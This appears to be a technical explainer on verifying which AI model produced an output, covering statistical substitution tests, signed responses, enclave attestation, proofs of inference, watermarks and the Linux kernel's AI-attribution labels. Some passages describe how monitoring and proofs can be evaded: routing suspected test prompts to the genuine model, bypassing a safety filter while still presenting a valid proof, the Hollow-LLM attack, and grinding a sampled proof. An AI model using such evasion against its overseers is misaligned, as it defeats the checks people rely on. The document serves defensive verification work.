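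As a simplified example, suppose that at each of 30 tokens, the claimed model uses its most likely word 90% of the time and an alternative 10% of the time. Its replies contain three alternatives on average, with a standard deviation of √(30 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 1.64. A reply with nine alternatives scores (9 − 3)/1.64, or about 3.7. API-TAIL treats any reply that scores above 3 as atypical.

If an honest provider raises the temperature so that the alternative appears 20% of the time, about 48 honest replies in a batch of 200 would contain eight or more alternatives, which still gives a score above 3. API-TAIL therefore first searches for the temperature at which the batch as a whole looks normal. At the 20% setting, a typical reply has six alternatives, with a standard deviation of 2.19. A reply then needs 13 alternatives to count as atypical, and fewer than one honest reply in 200 would have that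 many. But a cheaper model's replies tend to include some that stay improbable at any temperature.

Other settings an honest provider might use, such as a penalty for repeating words, don't have quite the same effect as changing the temperature. The researchers therefore ran the claimed models themselves under 16 to 19 settings and chose a threshold that each setting would exceed at most 5% of the time. For 200 requests, the test raised an alarm when the number of atypical replies exceeded a threshold of five to eight, depending on the model and the length of the replies.

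The threshold kept the false-alarm rate to at most 6.9% on each of 26 commercial endpoints that showed no sign of unusual settings. This depends on having the right list of settings. When Mei and colleagues left out repetition penalties and similar settings, the test flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of audits with short replies. Even with the full list, one provider that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones.

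CertClaim, the method Lu and colleagues propose, includes the list in the provider's claim, which becomes "this model, in one of these configurations". The list has six to nine configurations drawn from public documents. The auditor runs the genuine model in each configuration on coding tasks and records evidence such as the order in which the agent inspects, edits and tests code, how many calls it makes, and its answers to short probes. The auditor then gives the suspect service similar tasks and rejects the claim only if the service fits none of the configurations.

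All the evidence has to fit the same configuration. Suppose there are only two configurations and two kinds of evidence, with these p-values for the suspect service:

| Permitted configuration | Working pattern | Probe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.40 | 0.001 |
| Reasoning off | 0.001 | 0.40 |

The working pattern fits the genuine model with reasoning on, but the probe answers fit it with reasoning off. The service would pass if each kind of evidence were judged separately. For each configuration, CertClaim takes the smaller p-value and doubles it, because two kinds of evidence give two chances of a mismatch. The result is 0.002 for both configurations, so CertClaim rejects both and therefore rejects the claim.

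Lu and colleagues tested CertClaim in 18 combinations of claimed model, coding tool and task set, and its false-positive rate was statistically compatible with the 5% limit in all of them. With the threshold set to flag 1% of honest services, it detected 97% of substitutes on average. Most of its failures involved models made by blending the weights of Devstral, a coding model, with those of its predecessor. The researchers sampled closed models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 through a commercial gateway, so those results depend on the gateway having served the models it named.

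CertClaim also requires an honest provider to use one configuration for the whole audit. If the insurer had been halfway through an audit of Fable 5 when Anthropic replaced the biology filter in August, its samples would have come from both configurations and, taken together, might have matched neither, even if the service was honest.

Mei and colleagues count some copies with 4-bit weights as legitimate, but Lu and colleagues treat a 4-bit copy as a substitute, even if the model's developer published it. A customer who has tested a model at 16 bits and wants to keep that precision has to specify it in the contract, because a test can't determine what the reseller promised.

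### When the reseller swaps only some requests

A reseller that wants to save money without being caught can send most requests to the genuine model and the rest to a cheaper one. If it swaps a share r of requests at random, the chance that n test questions include at least one swapped reply is

1 − (1 − r)^n

For r = 0.1 and n = 20, the chance of getting at least one swapped reply is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. About two of the 20 replies would be swapped, but the test couldn't distinguish them from the other 18 if the cheaper model also output "blue".

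Mixing also shrinks the difference that the tests measure. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, describe the distribution of the reseller's answers as an average of the claimed model's and the substitute's, weighted by the share of requests each model answers. Suppose the claimed model answers "blue" 80% of the time and the substitute 30%. If the reseller sends every request to the substitute, the share of blue falls from 80% to 30%, and about fifteen answers from each endpoint will usually show the change. If it sends only a tenth of requests to the substitute, the share falls to 75%. By the usual formula for comparing two percentages, the insurer would then need about 1,100 answers from each endpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

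API-TAIL copes better because it looks for individual odd replies, though much depends on how closely the substitute resembles the claimed model. These are its detection rates for services claiming to run Qwen3.8-27B, using 200 requests with short replies:

| Substitute | 5% swapped | 10% swapped | 25% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model from the same family | 29% | 83% | 100% |
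| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 76% | 100% | 100% |

With 10% of requests swapped, about 20 of the 200 replies come from the substitute. Yet when the substitute was the previous release, audits detected it only 33% of the time. Doubling the number of requests raised the detection rate to 62%. Longer replies usually raised it too. But when the previous release was served from its developer's own platform and its replies were long, API-TAIL detected it at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them swapped.

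Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test did worse. After Mei and colleagues set both tests' thresholds so that the same honest settings passed, neither test detected the closest substitutes at 10% in the short-reply trials. To detect these substitutes at that level with either test, the customer would probably have to accept more false accusations.

All these figures assume that the reseller swaps requests at random. Miao and colleagues warn that it could instead inspect each prompt and send anything that looks like a test to the genuine model. None of the test questions would then be swapped, however many the customer sent. Their own method would be fairly easy to recognise because it asks the model to pick from short lists of letters, numbers or colours, and repeats each of its five questions 50 times. An audit costs less than five US cents on the four models they priced.

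Test questions are harder to single out when they look ordinary. API-TAIL uses everyday prompts and needs only one reply to each, and CertClaim's tasks resemble normal coding work. The insurer could replace the personal details in some of its old claims and send them from its usual account among the day's real ones. It should spread them over the working day, because a reseller might switch to the cheaper model only when its servers are busy, and an audit at 3 a.m. would miss that.

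### What a passed audit says about one letter

Suppose the insurer concludes from an audit that its reseller sent 10% of September's requests to a substitute model. Without further information, there is a one-in-ten chance that the burst-pipe letter came from the substitute. Examining the letter won't change that estimate much, because the genuine model occasionally produces an atypical reply and most replies from a close substitute look ordinary. The tests need hundreds of replies for the same reason.

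A pass is also weak evidence about any one letter. The insurer might test the service on 20 September and send the letter on the 24th, after the reseller has changed its supplier. Zhang and colleagues recommend inserting a few test questions every day or every few thousand requests, and they describe a pass as "absence of evidence of substitution rather than proof of authenticity". If the insurer stores dated results with its output records, it can show that the service behaved normally in the checks before and after 10:42 on the 24th. That would be useful in a dispute, but the reseller could still have sent that one request to a different model.

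Closer cooperation from the provider can make the evidence stronger. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, give an auditor a secret key that makes each model favour certain words in the short summary of its reasoning. The auditor can then check a single summary for the pattern. But a provider that generates the summary and the answer separately could attach a correctly marked summary to another model's letter. To tie the letter itself to a model, the provider would have to produce evidence about that response while generating it, for example with a signature or special hardware.

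## Signed, hardware-backed and mathematical proof of what ran

A provider can attach evidence to a single response, such as the burst-pipe letter, in several ways. It can sign the response, run its software on hardware that signs a statement about that software, or compute a mathematical proof that particular weights lead to the text. The main difference is in what the insurer still has to take on trust:

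| Evidence | What a successful check establishes | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Signed response | A known company signed this answer to this request | The company's honesty about how it produced the answer |
| Hardware attestation | A particular program handled this request | The hardware maker, and any outside service the program called |
| Proof of inference | Particular weights lead to this answer | The mathematics, the checking software, and knowing which weights they are |

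### A signature on each answer

AEX, the format Guan proposed in March 2026, works with the APIs companies already use. The insurer's software adds a field named `attestation` to its request. If the software marks the signature as required, a service that can't sign should return an error instead of an unsigned answer.

The provider returns its usual response with a signed object containing two digests. The *request commitment* is a digest of the request as the insurer sent it, and the *output commitment* is a digest of the complete response. The insurer recalculates both from its own copies and checks the signature with the signer's public key.

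Gateways often have good reason to add something to a request, such as a tracing number, so AEX lets the insurer choose whether the digest covers the whole request, everything except certain fields, or only certain fields. The last option also records which of those fields were absent. Suppose the insurer protects the system prompt field but sends no system prompt. If a gateway inserts one, the provider signs a digest that doesn't match the insurer's, and the check fails.

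The output commitment covers every field of the response, including the model's name. AEX does not prove which weights ran or that the provider added no hidden prompt. But if a provider signs a reply that names `claude-fable-5` when Opus 4.8 wrote it, the insurer has a signed false statement.

A streamed answer arrives in pieces, and somebody between the provider and the insurer could drop, reorder or cut off some of them. AEX links the pieces with a hash chain like the one in the insurer's log. Leaving out some fixed labels, the calculation is:

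chain_0 = SHA-256(r || e)

chain_i = SHA-256(chain_(i−1) || H_i)

Here r is the request commitment, e is the commitment to the request the provider actually ran (usually the same as r), and H_i is a digest of piece i and its position. Because the chain starts from the request, a stream signed for one claim fails the check if somebody attaches it to another.

Suppose a correct draft arrives in two pieces, "Approve the claim, pay £4,200" and "less the £500 excess", and the connection drops between them. The first piece reads like a complete decision. AEX requires a signature on the last piece, so the payment program can detect that something is missing. If the provider also signed a checkpoint after the first piece, the program can verify that the first piece is genuine. Guan gives the cases with and without a checkpoint different status codes, but the program shouldn't pay in either.

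AEX also allows intermediaries to rewrite requests openly. In the earlier example, a gateway shortened a long request and dropped the instruction "deduct the excess". A gateway that the insurer trusts can sign a *receipt* stating that it changed a request with one digest into a request with another. Several receipts can form a path from the request the insurer sent to the one the provider ran. If the gateway drops the instruction without signing a receipt, the path breaks and the check fails. With a receipt, the insurer learns that this gateway changed the request, but can't tell from the digests which words were removed.

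Similar receipts cover changes to the answer, such as deleting a bank account number. The provider signs the original and the gateway signs the change. The insurer may never see the original, and the receipt doesn't show that the deletion was correct or that the gateway deleted only what it had to.

Guan tested a prototype with simulated gateways and providers on a local machine. The tests support the design but provide little evidence of how it would run in a large commercial service.

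### Enclaves and remote attestation

A provider's signature can't show that the provider's software did what the provider claims, but trusted hardware can supply some of that evidence. An *enclave* is a protected area of a computer where the machine's operator can't read or alter a running program. When the enclave loads a program, the hardware or the cloud platform calculates a hash of it, called a *measurement*. In *remote attestation*, someone elsewhere checks a signed statement of that measurement.

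Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, set out the steps. Applied to the insurer, they would be:

1. A developer publishes a program's source code, and the insurer calculates the measurement it should have.
2. The enclave loads the program, and the platform measures it.
3. The program receives a request, produces a response, and hashes the two together.
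4. The platform signs a document containing the measurement and that hash, using a key the developer can't reach.
5. The insurer checks the signature, compares the measurement with its own, and recalculates the hash.

If the developer changes one line of the program, the measurement no longer matches. The hash in step 3 is trustworthy because anyone can read the published program that calculates it. However, the attestation doesn't identify private material, such as a secret system prompt, that the developer may load after the measurement.

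The insurer now has to trust whoever controls the signing key, such as Amazon or Intel. This adds little new risk for a company that already runs its claims system on Amazon's cloud.

### Proving that a safety filter ran

A developer who offers an AI agent to the public may claim that a filter checks its answers but skip the filter to save time, and users can't tell. Jin and colleagues used an enclave to address this problem. In their method, *proof-of-guardrail*, a published program passes everything that enters or leaves the agent through the filter. The private agent runs inside that program, so the developer can keep its instructions secret.

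The researchers ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in one of Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with GPT-5.1 as its model. They tried it with two filters: Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which picks out factual claims and checks them with web searches.

To test the protection, the researchers changed a line of the filter's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100, and the agent's response in another 100. The check caught every change. Hashes and signatures are designed to catch exactly these changes, so the result shows that the researchers put the parts together correctly, but not how the system would stand up to a skilled attacker.

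The enclave made each step between 25% and 38% slower:

| Step | In the enclave | Ordinary server | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 30% |
| Writing a response, safety questions | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 28% |
| Writing a response, factual questions | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 25% |

Producing the signed document took another tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour, about 18 times the $0.0104 for an ordinary server that could run the agent, because the enclave has to hold its whole operating system in memory. Over a 30-day month, that is about $138 instead of $7.50, a very small difference for an insurer.

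The filter's accuracy is a bigger problem than its overhead. Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe content in the test, and 41% of what it flagged as unsafe was harmless. An unsafe answer that the filter missed would still come with a valid proof. A dishonest developer can also study the published filter and keep trying until a harmful answer gets past it. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that bypasses its own filter and then presents the proof alongside false advice. They therefore write that the system "should not yet be interpreted or advertised as proof of safety".

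The enclave also didn't cover the models. The program called GPT-5.1 through an outside API and Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, a gateway. The attestation shows that the published program sent text to those services and handled the replies as its code specifies, but it doesn't show which weights produced the answer or did the filtering. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust the outside services.

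Running the model itself inside an enclave would provide evidence about the whole computation with a small loss of throughput. *FlashProve-Next* cites measurements on Nvidia's H100 graphics processor, where the protection reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 requests at once and by 15.4% with one request at a time. But noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the H100's declared protection doesn't extend to sophisticated physical attacks, and the provider has physical possession of the machine. The measured program would also have to hash the weights it loads and include the digest in the signed document. Otherwise, the correct program could load the wrong weights undetected.

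### What a gateway can prove about its route

Gateways need checking as much as providers do. A study of 428 LLM routers, cited in Wang and Tian's *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026), found some that inserted malicious code into the tool instructions a model returned. Wang and Tian use an enclave to run the part of the gateway that reads requests and chooses providers, and they let the customer influence that choice.

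The customer sends a *contract* with each request. It lists the permitted routes, each with a provider, model, account and web address. It also sets which route the gateway must try first, which failures allow it to switch routes, how many attempts it may make, and the prices. The gateway's operator has a policy in the same form, and the enclave permits only what both the contract and the policy allow. This is a useful way to tie rules to a single run because the operator can change routes and prices without changing the measured program.

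Suppose the insurer wants Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic's own API and permits Amazon Bedrock only after a timeout. The enclave and the insurer's software would apply the contract like this:

| Sequence of calls | Result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic answers | Accepted |
| Anthropic times out, Bedrock answers | Accepted |
| Bedrock answers without a call to Anthropic | Rejected, wrong starting point |
| Anthropic returns a permanent error, Bedrock answers | Rejected, only a timeout allows the switch |
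| Anthropic times out, Bedrock answers from an unlisted address | Rejected, wrong address |

A simple list of approved providers would have allowed the third and fourth cases.

When the response ends, the enclave signs a record of the calls, a digest of the response, the number of tokens the provider reported, and the expected charge. With invented prices of $10 per million input tokens, $1 for input the provider had cached, and $50 for output, a call with 3,000 input tokens (1,000 of them cached) and 400 output tokens would cost

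(10 × 2,000 + 1 × 1,000 + 50 × 400) / 1,000,000 = $0.041

If the gateway's invoice shows $0.06, the insurer can prove the overcharge, provided the token counts are right. The enclave gets those counts from the provider and can't check them.

The provider can also run a different model behind the correct address. If Anthropic's classifier passed a Fable 5 request to Opus 4.8, the gateway's record of calls would show one successful call to Anthropic for Fable 5. The insurer would still have to read the fields in Anthropic's response to detect the fallback.

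In controlled software tests that sent requests one at a time, Wang and Tian measured less than half a millisecond of added delay for 95% of requests. Their enclave prototype completed 30 live streaming requests, but each had only one route, so those runs didn't test the rules for switching routes.

### How a proof can be cheaper to check than the computation

A proof of inference doesn't rely on special hardware. Language models spend most of their computing time multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices, and checking a multiplication takes far less work than doing it.

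Suppose a provider multiplies two small matrices, writing each row in brackets:

A = [1, 2], [3, 4]

B = [5, 6], [7, 8]

It claims that the product is [19, 22], [43, 51], although the last number should be 50. The checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 3, and multiplies B by them. B's first row gives 5 × 1 + 6 × 3 = 23 and the second gives 31. Multiplying A by 23 and 31 gives 85 and 193. Multiplying the claimed product by 1 and 3 should give the same pair, but it gives 85 and 196, which exposes the error.

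If the checker had picked 1 and 0, both calculations would have given 19 and 43, and the check would have missed the error. The numbers therefore have to be unpredictable, and real systems draw them from a very large range. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, ordinary matrix multiplication takes a billion multiplications of individual numbers, while this check takes about three million.

The checker in this example needs to see A and B, which a provider with secret weights won't allow. Proofs of inference therefore begin with a *commitment* to the weights, a short fingerprint that the provider publishes in advance and can't later match to different weights. A proof is *zero-knowledge* if it reveals nothing about the weights except that the claim is true.

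### FlashProve and the integer model

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic and outside collaborators published FlashProve, described in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). It generates a zero-knowledge proof that the model identified by a cryptographic commitment produces a given reply. The researchers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token.

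According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the provider takes about 39 minutes to create the commitment, which covers roughly 16 million requests. A customer downloads the 6.5 MB commitment once and a proof of about 19 MB for each request of 1,024 tokens. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. The proving program handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100, so a 1,000-token request takes about nine seconds. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

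FlashProve is fast for a proof system, but *FlashProve-Next* reports that a proof takes 71 to 93 times the graphics-processor time that an efficient server needs to process the same text as a prompt. If that processing cost a tenth of a penny for the burst-pipe letter, the proof would cost another seven to nine pence. The insurer might pay that for a disputed letter, but probably not for every letter it sends.

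The limit of 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 English words, is a bigger problem. The letter and its template might fit, but a household policy wouldn't, so FlashProve couldn't cover the second model call, which read the policy and missed the £500 excess.

The rounding that makes replays unreliable is an even more basic problem for mathematical proofs. Proof systems calculate exactly with whole numbers, so FlashProve proves the output of an integer version of Llama 4 Maverick, which doesn't always choose the same words as the version a server normally runs. In *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, Ticong reports a test of 192 replies from a conventional server, none of which matched the integer model's first choice at every token. An honest provider that served the model in the usual way would have failed the strictest check on all 192. A looser check tolerates some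 mismatches, but it is also easier for a dishonest provider to pass.

*Sable* (2026), another proof system, proves a calculation that fixes every rounding step in advance. On Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, its figures work out to 15 to 24 seconds per 1,000 tokens. *Sable* isn't zero-knowledge, so it is better suited to models with published weights than to Claude or GPT.

Customers also have to place some trust in the checking software. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the protocol's security and to build a slow reference checker. The fast checker that customers would use has no such guarantee, though it agreed with the slow one on every test proof. According to Help Net Security, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe the same system. Infobae also mentions a risk that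 the time needed to produce a proof might leak information about the weights.

Even a perfect proof identifies the weights only by their commitment. Someone still has to establish that this commitment belongs to the model the insurer tested on its 2,000 old claims. *FlashProve-Next* also describes an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a provider commits to a nominally huge model with many weights set to zero or arranged so that most of the computation can be skipped. The proof is valid because those weights did produce the answer, but the customer pays for a large model and gets what is effectively a small one.

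### Proving samples of the real computation

Liang Song, an independent researcher, designed FlashProve-Next to avoid the integer version. The provider serves the model normally and records intermediate results. After the response ends, it commits to the record and proves only a random sample of the steps. Each sampled step must match a recalculation from its recorded inputs, within the error that normal rounding could cause. Because every check starts from recorded values, small errors don't build up over the length of a letter.

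The commitment also covers the number format, the hidden system prompt and the rule for picking each token. A customer could therefore confirm that the provider used the system prompt it committed to, without seeing the prompt.

If at least half of the computation is wrong, the chance that k random samples all miss the errors is at most 0.5^k. Ten samples would catch such a provider 99.9% of the time if it had only one attempt. But a hash of the record determines the samples, so a dishonest provider can keep making small changes to the record in private until the samples miss the errors. Song allows for 2^64 attempts. With 105 samples, the chance that any attempt succeeds is at most 2^64 × 2^(−105) = 2^(−41), or about one in two trillion. The system takes 105 samples from each of three groups of steps, 315 in all. If an outside auditor supplies a random number after the provider has committed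 to the record, 153 samples are enough for a weaker guarantee of about one in a million.

At the default settings, these guarantees begin only when half of the work is wrong, so a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every response and still pass. Lowering the threshold to a tenth takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times the resources for the proof. Song argues that the common ways of saving money are much cruder than this, and that sending a request to a cheaper model makes practically every step wrong. That is a fair answer for a customer worried about cheap substitutes, but it doesn't help an insurer worried about one figure, since the amount in a letter is only a few tokens long. Song acknowledges that the system doesn't protect against small changes to the output.

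Honest providers can also fail the check if their software rounds more coarsely than they declared. Song checked 3,024 rows from two kinds of operation under a default setting of PyTorch, a widely used AI library, and 2,268 fell outside the permitted range. Correcting the setting and one related calculation slowed the server by 1.2% to 2.7%. With the corrected arithmetic, the checker raised no false alarms on nearly 393,000 blocks of computation from two small models. In a separate test with fewer samples than the full system uses, the checker rejected all 13 attacks, including 4-bit weights, skipped layers and an altered system prompt.

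With the new design, proving a reply still takes much longer than generating it. For Qwen3-0.6B, a model several hundred times smaller than Llama 4 Maverick, a full proof took about 570 seconds for a reply that took 5.54 seconds to generate, a ratio of 103. That ratio is for a server handling one request at a time. In Song's speed tests on another graphics card, the same model produced 356 tokens a second for one request and 8,468 for 32 requests together, so the ratio for a busy server would probably be much higher. Song suggests proving at most 1% of responses. Even at a ratio of 103, proving 1% would roughly double the total computing needed.

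The first version also leaves out separate safety classifiers, so it could show that Fable 5's weights produced a medical summary, but not which edition of the biology filter checked the request. The work is a single-author preprint, and the full argument that the newest version's proof reveals nothing about the weights is unfinished.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a method that reduces computation much further by accepting weaker evidence. The provider commits to the model's intermediate values and reveals a randomly chosen path through them. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by an older system, zkLLM. The saving depends on the assumption that a substitute model's internal values differ enough to be detected, and someone might build a substitute whose values do not.

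### Running the model again

A checker who has the weights can run the text through the model again and doesn't need a proof. TOPLOC, one of the methods that *FlashProve-Next* reviews, has the provider save a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's internal values for every 32 tokens. A 320-token letter would need ten fingerprints, or about 2.6 kilobytes. The checker runs the finished letter through its own copy of the model and compares the values, allowing for small differences between machines. Checking the letter is faster than writing it because the model can process all the words of a finished text together.

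DiFR has two versions. One repeats the provider's random choices with the same seed and compares the tokens, and the other compares compressed internal values. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the second version separated 4-bit copies from the original using only two output tokens. It scored above 0.999, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. The statistical tests in the previous section needed hundreds of replies because they used only the text.

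The insurer can't use either method on Fable 5. A checker needs the weights, the complete text the model read (including hidden instructions) and, for some methods, the random seed. Anthropic's customers have only the part of the text they wrote. An auditor working inside Anthropic could run such checks and report the results, but the insurer would then have to trust the auditor.

Checking is more practical when the weights are published. An insurer that buys DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from a reseller could rent a large machine for an hour and check a few dozen letters, if the reseller supplied the fingerprints and disclosed any prompt it had added. A reseller that swaps models has good reason to refuse, so the insurer would have to require both in the contract.

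### What providers offered by November 2026

Researchers had been asking for something like FlashProve. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes proving which model version is running as feasible and commercially useful, and notes that Anthropic had publicly committed to building a prototype. Anthropic has now built one, but customers can't order Claude with a proof attached. Ticong reports that the code repository describes FlashProve as an unmaintained research artefact and that Anthropic has announced no use of it in its commercial services. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, which relays a TechCrunch story, reports no plans to introduce it at Anthropic or any other laboratory.

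A company called Attestable claims to prove between 53 and 77 tokens a second on a different model, but Infobae notes that it hasn't published its code. When noze examined the claims in August, outsiders could not repeat the measurements or review the method.

Hardware attestation is closer to everyday use. In November 2025, Google introduced Private AI Compute, which runs models in enclaves. It is designed to keep users' data private, which is different from telling a business customer which model version wrote a particular answer. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a research collaboration on similar technology to protect model weights and user data, rather than a product customers can buy.

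The insurer can already rent an enclave from Amazon and run its own gateway and privacy filter inside it. It could then prove to a court or a regulator that the filter had checked the burst-pipe letter and that its software had sent the request to Anthropic. It would still depend on the `model` field in Anthropic's reply for the name of the model that wrote the letter.

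## Keeping the record attached as the output is copied and edited

When the burst-pipe letter leaves the insurer, record R-1003 stays in the insurer's database. The policyholder might forward the letter to a solicitor, who pastes two sentences into an email to a builder. The builder then sees a figure of £4,200 but can't tell that a model drafted it and nobody reviewed it. A *provenance label* is the part of the output record that travels with the output, so later readers can find this out. The label can be in the file, in a separate store that readers can search, or in the wording itself.

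### Where the label can sit

The insurer's software could put the label in the file's metadata, the hidden fields that hold details such as the author's name. The best-known format for this is C2PA, the specification behind "content credentials". *Towards Computational Provenance* (Belay, 2026) describes it as binding signed claims about origin and editing history to digital content. The label stays with the file when the complete file is copied. But a program that doesn't support the format may drop the label when it saves the file, and pasting two sentences into an email doesn't copy the metadata.

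If the insurer stores the label separately, the letter needs only a reference, such as "R-1003" printed in the footer. The insurer keeps the label and a digest of the letter under that number. A reader also has to check that the digest of the letter they received matches the stored one, because someone could alter the sum and leave the footer unchanged, so that the letter points to a genuine record of a different text.

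The insurer should calculate the digest from the plain text after standardising spaces and line breaks. A digest of the whole file would no longer match if somebody converted the letter from Word to PDF, even if every word stayed the same. The insurer can also store a digest for each sentence. If a letter has 12 sentences and somebody edits one, the other 11 will still match. Stock phrases such as "Yours sincerely" will also match other letters, so they can't identify a particular letter.

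A *text watermark* is a statistical mark in the wording. As the model writes, the provider's software uses a secret key to make some words slightly more likely than others. Google's SynthID-Text works in this general way. In a simplified example, the key favours half the possible words at each of 200 points in a letter. Unmarked text would contain about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 7.1. If the watermark raises the share to 65%, the letter contains 130, which is 4.2 standard deviations above the average. Fewer than one unmarked letter in 10,000 would contain that many.

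Suppose somebody paraphrases the letter and replaces 120 of its 200 words. About 52 of the 80 remaining words and 60 of the 120 new ones would be favoured, for a total of 112. That is only 1.7 standard deviations above the average, and about one in 20 unmarked letters would score at least as high. But changing £4,200 to £14,200 barely affects the count, so the watermark would still indicate that a model wrote the letter and would not show that the sum had changed.

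| What happens to the letter | Label in the metadata | Separate record | Text watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody copies the whole file | Stays | Reference and digest both work | Stays |
| Somebody pastes two sentences into an email | Disappears | Sentence digests work; the footer reference is gone | Probably too little text to detect it |
| Somebody changes one figure | A signed label no longer matches | The digest reveals the change | Stays, and doesn't reveal the change |
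| Somebody paraphrases the text | Stays with the file but no longer matches | Only the reference works, if it is still there | Weakens or disappears |
| Software converts Word to PDF | Depends on the software | A digest of the plain text usually works | Stays |

In *The Generative AI Paradox*, an essay on trust in digital evidence, Ferrara (2026) writes that watermarks help in controlled pipelines but that people can weaken, remove or bypass them elsewhere. He argues that high-stakes decisions need an auditable chain of custody.

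### How much can wording carry?

Most text watermarks show only that a model wrote the text. Belay, an independent researcher, tested whether wording could also carry information about what happened inside the model. He trained two small networks on a sum whose answer depends on an internal value from 0 to 15. For the inputs 1, 1, 2 and 1, the internal value is 4 and the answer is 5. If the experimenter forces the internal value to 12, the answer is still 5, so the answer alone doesn't reveal whether the value was changed.

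Trusted software recorded the internal value and protected the record with a keyed hash, a digest that nobody can calculate without a secret key. A text generator then filled the gaps in a fixed sentence template. At each gap it chose from eight interchangeable words, such as "Here", "Now" and "Presently", and slightly favoured four of them according to the recorded value. Each report had 24 gaps, and each run produced eight reports. The detector identified the right value for both runs in all 128 pairs, in each of two evaluations of each network.

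These are perfect scores on text that Belay designed for the test. He hasn't tested the method on freely written text or on text that somebody later edits or paraphrases. The method also encodes little information, since it took 192 word choices to distinguish 16 values, or 4 bits. The insurer's policy profile identifier, `ef2d127d-fcbcf165-7902699b`, has 96 bits. Encoding it at the same rate would take about 4,600 word choices, and a one-page letter has only a few hundred words. A scheme designed for capacity would need fewer word choices, but probably still too many for a one-page letter.

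Belay writes that where someone can store a separate record, an authenticated "sidecar" would be simpler and stronger. An insurer can nearly always do this, so it should put the label in a separate record and treat anything in the metadata or wording as a pointer to that record. The insurer should sign the record instead of using Belay's keyed hash, because anyone with the key needed to check a keyed hash can also forge one.

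### The Linux kernel drops the model's name

Programmers constantly copy and edit each other's work, so they have had to settle what a label should contain. The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs on most web servers. Its developers email proposed changes, called patches, to maintainers, who add them to the project's history as *commits*, each with a written message.

The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* guidance for version 7.0 told contributors who had used AI to add a line to the commit message in the form `Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]`, where the optional tools are specialised programs for analysing code. The sample line was `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse`. Contributors also had to add a separate `Signed-off-by` line. AI agents may not add this line, because only a human can certify that the project may legally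 use the code. The person who signs takes full responsibility for the patch.

On 1 July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, proposed reducing the line to `Assisted-by: LLM`. He complained that the project's history had become free advertising for AI companies, and that nobody had explained what the model names were for. Reviewers would still know from the shorter line to look carefully. Kicinski (2026) replied that he already used a script to delete the lines from patches to the kernel's networking code. He added that the label is most needed on patches from inexperienced developers who trust whatever the model writes, and that these developers tend to leave it out because they are ashamed or want full credit.

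According to another reply in the thread, 706 commits in the first test release of kernel 7.2 had the line, about 5% of the total, and the rule was widely ignored. Nobody knows how many of the other commits involved a model.

Some developers wanted to drop the line, but Stoakes (2026) quotes Greg KH, a senior maintainer, as wanting to keep the "signal" that someone had used a language model, whichever model it was. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* circulated the shorter version three weeks later and asked whether it would persuade maintainers to stop deleting the line. In reply, Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested recording how the developer had used the model, as in `LLM [design, codegen, tests]`. By August the development version of the Linux kernel guidance had adopted Brauner's wording. It also told AI assistants that find and fix bugs to state explicitly if they couldn't build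 or test a fix.

This is a reasonable choice for the kernel, where a named person vouches for each patch and other people can test the code. But if one model turns out to have made the same security mistake for a month, the maintainers can't list the commits it contributed to. The same choice would hurt the insurer more, because the error rate it measured on 2,000 old claims applies only to the model version it tested. Neither form of the line has room for a policy profile.

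The label covers a whole commit, even if a model wrote 5 lines of it and a person wrote 500. It is also stored in the project's history, so a programmer who copies a function into another project doesn't copy the label with it.

### Labels for individual lines of code

*Agent Trace* (2026), a format proposed by the coding-tool company Cursor, labels ranges of lines instead. Each record must have a version, an ID, a time and a list of files. For each file, it lists the conversations that contributed code, with the first and last line of every range. The record can also include the exact model, a digest of each range, and links to the conversation and the prompt. The type of contributor can be "human", "ai", "mixed" or "unknown".

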